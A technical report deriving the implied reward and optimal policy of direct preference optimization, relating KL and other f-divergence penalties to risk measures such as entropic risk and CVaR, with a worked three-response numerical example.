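# Implied reward and optimal policy under risk-sensitive KL-regularized preference objectives

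## Direct preference optimization, its implied reward, and measures of risk

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a function that gives higher scores to responses people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. DPO skips both stages and trains the language model directly on the pairs of responses, using the loss of an ordinary two-way classifier.

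Direct preference optimization uses a closed-form formula for the optimal policy. A policy is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, and the optimal one best trades average reward against the KL penalty for drifting from a reference policy. The formula can be solved for the reward, so a policy of this form determines the reward for which it is optimal, up to a constant for each prompt.

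A policy that always produces a mediocre answer can have the same average reward as one that mixes excellent answers with dreadful ones. In fields where rare bad outcomes matter greatly, such as medical treatment and finance, researchers often use other summaries of an uncertain payoff. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) gives these fields as reasons to look beyond the expected return in reinforcement learning. Replacing the mean with such a summary can change the optimal policy, the reward inferred from it and the loss that trains it, or leave all three unchanged, depending mostly on which uncertainty the summary covers.

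### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

Fix a prompt $x$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, meaning the model before preference training, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of response $y$. The objective that DPO inherits from RLHF is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

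The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference, and the KL coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

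To find the optimum with the penalty, define the Gibbs policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Put this into $J$, and the reference policy drops out of the sum:

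$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)\Big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. The maximum value is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is a risk measure of the reward.

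Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same policy a second way, by attaching a Lagrange multiplier to the constraint that probabilities sum to one and setting the derivative of the objective with respect to $\pi(y|x)$ to zero. This gives $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{constant}$, and because the objective is strictly concave in $\pi$, this stationary point is the maximum. The derivative method applies more widely than the first because it still gives a condition on the policy when the objective no longer reduces to a single KL divergence, though concavity must then be checked again.

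The inversion is already on the page. Write $\ell_\pi(x,y) = \log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the log-ratio of a policy $\pi$. Then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x),$$

and the implied reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy, equals the true reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. None of this involves an assumption about how people compare responses. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) stress this in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*: the Gibbs form follows from the KL penalty alone.

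The human judgments enter through the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Only a difference of rewards appears, so when one inserts the implied reward the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\,|\,x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)]\big).$$

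The cancellation matters in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models assign to two given texts. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ by a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and fits it by maximum likelihood. With $y_w$ the preferred and $y_l$ the rejected response of each pair in the data, the loss is

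$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

A gradient step on the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected response $y_l$. Each pair is weighted by $\beta$ times the probability, under the current implied reward, that $y_l$ is preferred to $y_w$, so pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin have little effect on the policy.

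Suppose people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, and let $d$ be the difference between the two responses' scaled log-ratios. The expected loss on this pair is $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$. Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(d) = p$. Minimizing the loss therefore fits $d$ to the preference probabilities without using expected reward or a KL penalty. The objective is needed only for the claim that $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the reward. If a policy is optimal for a different objective, its log-ratio may be a different function of the reward, and substituting the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model then gives a different loss, or no computable loss.

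A reward recovered this way is not unique. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, namely the one with $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}] = 1$, so the reparametrization loses no generality.

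These statements assume a policy that can take any distribution. A neural network trained on finitely many pairs only approximates such a policy, and how well it does so has to be tested. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to six billion parameters on continuing film reviews, summarizing forum posts and single-turn dialogue. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm then common in RLHF.

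### A prompt with three responses

A small example illustrates these formulas and, later, the risk-sensitive objectives. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and −3. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and $\beta = 4$. A represents an unusually good answer, B an ordinary one and C a rare harmful one. The figures that follow were calculated for this report.

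The factors $e^{r/4}$ are 1.649, 1.284 and 0.472. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.4946, 0.7704 and 0.0472, which sum to $Z = 1.3123$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the risk-neutral optimum.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 | 0.377 | 0.228 | 0.913 |
| B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.587 | −0.022 | −0.087 |
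| C | −3 | 0.10 | 0.036 | −1.022 | −4.087 |

Every implied reward is $\beta\log Z = 1.087$ below the true one, so the differences between implied rewards exactly match the true differences, which are 1 between A and B and 4 between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these differences mean that people prefer A to B 73.1 percent of the time and B to C 98.2 percent of the time. Minimizing the DPO loss with $\beta = 4$ on a large set of comparisons with those frequencies would recover the policy in the table.

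Response B loses a little probability even though its reward of 1 is above the reference policy's mean reward of 0.9. This is because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which is 1.087 here and is never below the mean.

The optimal policy has a mean reward of 1.233 and a penalty of 0.146, for an objective value of 1.087. The reference policy scores 0.9. A policy that always produces A has a reward of 2 but a penalty of $4\log(1/0.30) \approx 4.82$, so it scores −2.82. Because the penalty is this heavy, the best policy remains close to the reference and still gives the harmful response in about one answer in 28.

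### Measures of risk

If we use the mean to decide whether one in 28 is acceptable, gains elsewhere can offset C at a fixed rate. A risk functional can give a different answer. It is a rule $\rho$ that turns a random reward $X$ into one number, where higher is better, and in the usual theory it must satisfy three conditions.

- Monotonicity: if $X \geq Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X) \geq \rho(Y)$.
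- Translation: a sure bonus adds exactly itself, $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$.
- Concavity: $\rho(tX + (1-t)Y) \geq t\rho(X) + (1-t)\rho(Y)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, so blending two payoffs never scores worse than the blend of their scores.

The mean satisfies all three and is the risk-neutral case. Many authors define a risk measure with the opposite sign, so that it falls as rewards rise and is convex where $\rho$ is concave. Mortensen and Talebi give that definition in an appendix, but the functional they maximize rises with rewards, as $\rho$ does.

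The translation property matters for preference data because comparisons fix the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Without the property, that arbitrary constant could change the optimal policy. Ordinary expected utility has this defect. The certainty equivalent of $X$ under a utility function $U$ is the sure amount $c$ with $U(c) = \mathbb{E}[U(X)]$. For a square-root utility, an even chance of 0 or 4 has a certainty equivalent of 1. Adding 5 to both payoffs raises the certainty equivalent to 6.85, but the translation property requires 6. Concavity is also hard to get. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) recalls that, for utilities defined on the whole real line, the certainty equivalent is concave only when $U$ is linear or exponential.

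The exponential case is entropic risk. With risk aversion $\lambda > 0$,

$$\rho_\lambda(X) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big].$$

Entropic risk tends to the mean as $\lambda$ goes to zero and to the worst possible outcome as $\lambda$ grows. For small $\lambda$ it is close to $\mathbb{E}[X] - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\mathrm{Var}(X)$. In the example, rewards under the reference policy have mean 0.9 and variance 1.89. At $\lambda = 0.1$ their entropic risk is 0.796, and the approximation gives 0.806. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the entropic risk is 0.161, but the approximation gives 0.428, because variance treats spread above and below the mean alike, and almost all of the spread here is below it.

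Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) looks at the bad side alone. At tail level $\alpha$ it is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, the lower-tail convention that Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) also adopt in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that it is also the solution of a one-variable maximization:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - X, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

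The derivative of the bracket with respect to $\eta$ is $1 - P(X < \eta)/\alpha$. It is positive when less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the outcomes lies below $\eta$ and negative when more than $\alpha$ does, so the maximum is at the $\alpha$-quantile. In the example, the worst fifth of the reference policy's answers consists of all the C's (probability 0.10) and an equal mass of B's, with an average of $(0.1\cdot(-3) + 0.1\cdot 1)/0.2 = -1$. The formula gives the same value, since the 0.2-quantile is 1 and $1 - \tfrac{1}{0.2}\cdot 0.1\cdot 4 = -1$.

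The mean-variance criterion, which Markowitz brought to portfolio choice, is $\mathbb{E}[X] - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\mathrm{Var}(X)$ for an aversion $\kappa > 0$. It satisfies translation and concavity but not monotonicity. For example, with $\kappa = 1$, a bet that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability has mean 5 and variance 25, so it scores −7.5. This is below the score of a sure 0, although the bet never pays less than 0. Mean-variance is therefore not a risk functional in the sense above, and it is useful mainly as an approximation.

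Ben-Tal and Teboulle brought the three under one formula, the optimized certainty equivalent:

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(X) = \sup_{\eta}\big\{\eta + \mathbb{E}[u(X - \eta)]\big\},$$

where $u$ is a concave, nondecreasing utility with $u(0) = 0$ and slope 1 at zero (for a kinked $u$, a range of slopes that includes 1). *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* (2025) repeats their economic reading. A person who expects an uncertain sum $X$ consumes $\eta$ of it now, at face value, and leaves the remainder $X - \eta$ to the future, where its worth is $u(X - \eta)$. The optimized certainty equivalent is the value of the best split. The maximizing $\eta$ is the reference level, and where $u$ is smooth it solves $\mathbb{E}[u'(X - \eta)] = 1$.

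The translation property holds because shifting $\eta$ by $c$ along with $X$ adds $c$ to the value. Monotonicity holds because $u$ is nondecreasing. Concavity holds because the bracket is jointly concave in $X$ and $\eta$, and maximizing over $\eta$ preserves concavity. Since $u$ is concave with $u(0) = 0$ and slope 1 at zero, $u(z) \leq z$, so the optimized certainty equivalent never exceeds the mean.

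For $u(z) = (1 - e^{-\lambda z})/\lambda$, the condition on the reference level is $e^{\lambda\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda X}] = 1$. Its solution is the entropic risk, and the utility term is zero there. The utility $-\max(-z, 0)/\alpha$ gives exactly the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For $z - \kappa z^2/2$, the bracket equals $\mathbb{E}[X] - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\mathbb{E}[(X - \eta)^2]$, which is largest at $\eta = \mathbb{E}[X]$. These reference levels agree with those that *Concentration Bounds for Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Estimation* (2024) lists for losses. The last column below gives the value of each functional on the rewards of the example's reference policy, with $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.5$.

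| Functional | Utility $u(z)$ | Reference level | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $z$ | any | $\mathbb{E}[X]$ | 0.900 |
| Entropic risk | $(1 - e^{-\lambda z})/\lambda$ | the entropic risk itself | $-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda X}]$ | 0.161 |
| CVaR | $-\max(-z,0)/\alpha$ | the $\alpha$-quantile | mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ | −1.000 |
| Mean-variance | $z - \kappa z^2/2$ | the mean | $\mathbb{E}[X] - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\mathrm{Var}(X)$ | 0.428 |

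The quadratic utility decreases beyond $z = 1/\kappa$, which breaks the rule that $u$ must not decrease. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) therefore counts mean-variance as an optimized certainty equivalent but not as a "standard" one. Some authors repair the utility by holding $u$ flat beyond its peak, as Mortensen and Talebi do for $\kappa = 1$. The repaired functional is monotone and values the even chance of 0 or 10 at 0.5 instead of −7.5, but it is no longer mean-variance in general. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) gives the condition for the two to agree, that no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1. For general $\kappa$ the margin becomes $1/\kappa$. The reference policy of the example meets this condition at $\kappa = 0.5$, where the margin is 2, because its best reward is 1.1 above its mean.

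Doubling every reward doubles the CVaR, but under entropic risk it gives $\rho_\lambda(2X) = 2\rho_{2\lambda}(X)$, which doubles the risk aversion as well. *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* reports Ben-Tal and Teboulle's result that an optimized certainty equivalent scales in proportion to the reward, as CVaR does, only if its utility consists of two linear pieces that meet at zero. A value of $\lambda$ is therefore meaningful only once the unit of reward is fixed. The Bradley–Terry model fixes this unit, since a reward difference of one corresponds to a 73.1 percent preference.

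The optimized certainty equivalent is concave in payoffs, in the sense defined above, but convex in probabilities, and choosing a policy means choosing probabilities. For any fixed $\eta$, the bracket in its definition is linear in the outcome probabilities, and a supremum of linear functions is convex. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* states the same two properties for losses, with the signs reversed. When a risk functional acts on the policy's own randomness, the objective is therefore a convex function minus $\beta$ times a strictly convex one, so it may not have the strict concavity that made the Gibbs policy the only optimum.

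Notation varies enough between papers to cause confusion. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) and *Concentration Bounds for Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Estimation* both treat $X$ as a loss and minimize over $\eta$ with a convex disutility, which amounts to replacing $u(z)$ with $-u(-z)$. The latter also labels CVaR by the fraction of the distribution it excludes, so its level 0.95 is $\alpha = 0.05$ here. Several papers write $\beta$ for the risk parameter, but here $\beta$ always means the KL coefficient.

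### Four places for risk

A risk functional acts on a random quantity, and preference training has four that it could act on. A whole response counts as one action throughout, so there is no need to choose between applying the functional at every step and applying it once to the total. Much of the work on sequential decisions is about that choice.

Randomness arises, to begin with, from the sampled response. The policy draws $y$ at random, so the reward it earns is random even if everyone knows $r$ exactly. The objective becomes

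$$\rho_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last column of the table above gives values of this $\rho$ at $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the penalty is zero. The policy shapes the distribution that $\rho$ evaluates, so how much a bad response counts can depend on how likely the other responses are.

The reward of a single response may be uncertain. Half the raters may value response A at 4 and half at 0, or several reward models trained on the same data may score it differently. Write $R(x,y)$ for the uncertain reward. The functional $\rho$ now applies to each response's reward before averaging over responses, and the objective is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\rho(R(x,y))\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. An even split between 4 and 0 has the same mean as a unanimous 2, but a risk-averse $\rho$ gives it a lower value.

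Risk can also come from the response used for comparison. To judge a response by how often it wins, we need an opponent $y'$, drawn from a fixed distribution $\mu$ or from the policy itself, and the chance of winning depends on which opponent is drawn. In the example, if opponents are drawn from the reference policy, A wins with probability 0.5 against another A, 0.731 against B and 0.993 against C. A risk functional over $y'$ combines these three probabilities into one score for A. Azar and colleagues built the Ψ-preference objective on such preference probabilities, and Wachi and colleagues describe it as an extension of DPO.

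Finally, $\rho$ can act on the reward net of the KL penalty,

$$G_\pi(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_\pi(x,y),$$

where $\ell_\pi$ is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference, as before.

Rafailov and colleagues note that the standard RLHF recipe gives PPO the net reward $G_\pi(x,y)$ as its reward, and Korbak and colleagues use it to rewrite the penalized problem as plain reward maximization. The mean of $G_\pi$ under $\pi$ is $J(\pi)$. Replacing that mean with the risk functional $\rho$ gives the objective $\rho_{y\sim\pi}[G_\pi(x,y)]$, with no penalty left outside $\rho$. In the example, the policy that always produces A always receives a reward of 2 and a net reward of −2.82. For the reference policy, reward and net reward are equal because its log-ratios are all zero.

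Most of these distinctions disappear when the risk measure is the mean. Averaging an uncertain reward over its uncertainty and over responses gives a single expectation, and the penalty can be subtracted before or after averaging. The comparison response also does not affect how responses rank when they are scored by the reward difference $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ with $y'$ drawn from a fixed $\mu$, because averaging over $y'$ subtracts the same constant from every response to $x$.

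## Divergence penalties and risk measures as two forms of one formula

### The best value is a certainty equivalent

The largest value that the KL-regularized objective can reach, $\beta\log Z(x)$, depends on the reward only through its distribution under the reference policy. With the prompt left out of the notation,

$$\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

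The right-hand side is the entropic risk formula with $\lambda = -1/\beta$, so it is the certainty equivalent of a risk-seeking person with the convex utility $e^{r/\beta}$. In the three-response example, this person would be indifferent between a sure reward of 1.087 and one draw from the reference policy, although the draw has a mean reward of only 0.9. The certainty equivalent falls toward that mean as $\beta$ grows, and rises toward 2, the reward of the best response, as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

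Probability theorists call this identity the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and the Gibbs policy is the distribution that attains the maximum. A mirror image exists for risk aversion:

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{-\lambda r}\big] = \min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, state both versions for costs and note that the same exponential tilt solves both. With $\lambda = 1/4$, the minimum in the example is 0.599, and the minimizing distribution raises the probability of the harmful response C from 0.10 to 0.246. The formula is risk-seeking when the policy picks the tilted distribution, which puts the value above the mean, and risk-averse when an opponent picks it, which puts the value below the mean. In the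 control problems of Bhole and colleagues, the agent chooses its policy, so the weight on the policy's KL term is always positive, while the weight on changes to the environment may have either sign.

Since the value depends only on the rewards of reference samples, one can approximate the optimum without training. Soft best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds that of the Gibbs policy, which it approaches as $N$ grows.

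The identity also limits how much reward any policy can gain, because it implies $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \leq \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every $\pi$ and every positive $\beta$, even if $\pi$ was not trained with that $\beta$. Suppose the rewards have sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy, so that for some $\sigma^2$ the logarithmic term is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The gain over the reference is then at most $\sigma^2/(2\beta) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, and minimizing over $\beta$ gives the bound $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this bound to explain why experiments repeatedly found reward gains that grow with the square root of the KL divergence. In the example, the gain is 0.333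 and the bound is 0.371. This bound takes $\sigma^2$ to be the variance 1.89, which is valid here because tilting toward better responses only reduces the variance.

### From KL to any f-divergence

The KL divergence is one of the $f$-divergences. Let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the density ratio, and let $f$ be a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The $f$-divergence is $D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(w)]$, and $f(w) = w\log w$ gives the KL divergence. Adding a multiple of $w - 1$ to $f$ does not change $D_f$, because $w - 1$ averages to zero under the reference policy, so we can also take $f$ to be smallest at $w = 1$.

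The regularized problem is now to choose ratios $w \geq 0$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w] = 1$ that maximize $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w r - \beta f(w)]$. Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the constraint:

$$\eta + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w\,(r - \eta) - \beta f(w)\big].$$

For any policy this equals the objective, whatever $\eta$ is. Without the constraint, each response has its own separate maximization over $w$, and the answer is the convex conjugate $f^*(s) = \sup_{w\geq 0}\{ws - f(w)\}$, evaluated at $s = (r-\eta)/\beta$ and multiplied by $\beta$. Every $\eta$ therefore gives an upper bound on the objective. The maximizing ratio is the derivative of $f^*$, and at the $\eta$ for which these ratios average to one they form a genuine policy, which attains the bound. Hence

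$$\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\} = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{r-\eta}{\beta}\Big)\Big]\Big\}, \qquad \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = (f^*)'\Big(\frac{r-\eta}{\beta}\Big).$$

The right-hand side equals $-\mathrm{OCE}_u(-r)$, where $\mathrm{OCE}_u$ is the optimized certainty equivalent with $u(z) = -\beta f^*(-z/\beta)$. It takes a minimum over the reference level $\eta$ and uses a convex function of $r - \eta$, whereas an optimized certainty equivalent takes a maximum and uses a concave function. It is never below the mean, because the reference policy has zero penalty. Principi and Maccheroni (2022), in *Conditional divergence risk measures*, credit the underlying duality to Ben-Tal and Teboulle and extend it to a decision maker who already has partial information about the outcome.

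Some developers limit the divergence to $D_f \leq \varepsilon$ instead of penalizing it with a fixed coefficient. The coefficient then becomes another variable, and the best mean reward is the minimum over $\eta$ and $t > 0$ of $\eta + t\varepsilon + t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f^*((r-\eta)/t)]$. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (Dommel and Pichler, 2020) defines a family of risk measures by this expression and proves that they lie between the mean and the largest outcome and, like CVaR, scale in proportion to the payoffs. In the example, a KL limit of 0.0365 again gives the Gibbs policy with $t = 4$, and the value is that policy's mean reward, 1.233.

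### Three penalties worked out

For the KL divergence, $f^*(s) = e^s - 1$. The reference level equals the value, $\eta = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, as it does for risk-averse entropic risk, and the Gibbs policy has density ratio $e^{(r-\eta)/\beta}$.

A hard cap on the density ratio is a different kind of penalty. Let departures from the reference be free as long as no response becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely, and forbid anything beyond that. Then $f^*(s) = \max(s, 0)/\alpha$, the coefficient $\beta$ cancels, and the value is

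$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\max(r - \eta, 0)\big]\Big\},$$

the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for the average of the best fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, or upper-tail CVaR. (Maximizing the average of the worst outcomes is a separate problem with a different solution.) The optimal policy throws away every response below the threshold $\eta$ and makes every response above it $1/\alpha$ times as likely. Responses exactly at the threshold fill the remaining probability. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the policy produces A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, for a value of 1.6. With $\alpha = 0.9$ it keeps all the A's and B's at the same ratio of 1.11, so nobody could tell from this policy that A is better than B.

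The chi-squared penalty, $f(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2$, has the conjugate $s + s^2/2$ for $s \geq -1$ and $-\tfrac12$ below that. As long as no ratio reaches zero, $w = 1 + (r-\eta)/\beta$, the constraint makes $\eta$ the mean, and the value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r)}{2\beta}.$$

This holds when the worst reward is at most $\beta$ below the mean. In the example it is 3.9 below and $\beta = 4$, so the formula applies and gives 1.136. At $\beta = 2$ the formula would give 1.373, but the true optimum gives C zero probability and reaches 1.272. Any smooth penalty with $f''(1) = 1$ agrees with the mean-plus-variance formula to leading order when $\beta$ is large, because the policy then stays where $f$ is nearly quadratic. The KL value of 1.087 is lower than 1.136 because the spread in the example comes mostly from a bad response, and the KL penalty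 is steep for removing the last of that response's probability. Papers differ on whether the penalty includes the factor of one half. Mroueh uses $(w-1)^2$, which doubles the penalty and changes the variance term to $\mathrm{Var}/(4\beta)$.

The table adds the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which swaps the two policies. The cap uses $\alpha = 0.5$, and all other entries use $\beta = 4$. Here $s = (r-\eta)/\beta$.

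| Penalty | $f(w)$ | $f^*(s)$ | Density ratio | Matching risk measure | Value | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $w\log w - w + 1$ | $e^s - 1$ | $e^s$ | entropic risk, risk-seeking sign | 1.087 | 0.036 |
| Forward KL | $w - 1 - \log w$ | $-\log(1-s)$ | $1/(1-s)$ | inverted optimized certainty equivalent with logarithmic utility | 1.063 | 0.049 |
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ | $s + s^2/2$ if $s \geq -1$, else $-\tfrac12$ | $\max(1+s, 0)$ | mean plus $\mathrm{Var}/(2\beta)$ for small tilts | 1.136 | 0.0025 |
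| Cap at $1/\alpha$ | 0 up to $1/\alpha$, then infinite | $\max(s,0)/\alpha$ | $1/\alpha$ above $\eta$, 0 below | upper-tail CVaR | 1.600 | 0 |

### Why f-DPO keeps a usable loss

DPO works because the normalizer cancels when one subtracts two implied rewards. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked whether it still cancels under other divergences. They start from a policy with a multiplicative normalizer $Z$, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,(f')^{-1}(r/\beta)/Z$. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta f'(Z\,\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For the KL penalty, $f'$ is a logarithm, so $Z$ becomes an added constant and cancels. For other penalties, $Z$ stays inside $f'$ and does not cancel.

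The multiplicative form is also not the optimum in general. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the regularized problem unchanged, but only for an exponential does it change $(f')^{-1}(r/\beta)$ by a common factor. With the chi-squared penalty in the example, the multiplicative policy scores 1.128 against the true maximum of 1.136. Normalization has to enter as a shift of the reward, which is the role of $\eta$ above. The optimality condition, including a multiplier $a(y) \geq 0$ for the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative, is

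$$r(y) = \eta + \beta f'\Big(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big) - a(y), \qquad a(y)\,\pi^*(y) = 0.$$

If every response keeps some probability, all the $a(y)$ are zero, and the implied reward is $\beta f'(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. Wang and colleagues guarantee this by requiring that $f'$ be invertible and undefined at zero. The KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences qualify. Their loss, f-DPO, replaces the scaled log-ratio in the DPO loss with $\beta f'$ of the density ratio:

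$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta f'\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\Big) - \beta f'\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big)\Big].$$

The forward KL case shows the error that comes from computing a policy's implied rewards with the formula for another penalty. Here $f'(w) = -1/w$ up to a constant, and the optimal policy in the example has implied rewards of −3.18, −4.18 and −8.18. Each is 5.18 below the true reward, so the gaps of 1 and 4 are exact. Applying ordinary DPO's formula, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, to the same policy would give gaps of 1.09 and 2.68, which understates how bad C is.

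Chi-squared fails Wang and colleagues' condition because its derivative is finite at zero. At $\beta = 4$ every response in the example keeps some probability, so the reward is still recoverable. At $\beta = 2$ the policy gives C zero probability, and any reward for C at or below −0.89 would produce the same policy.

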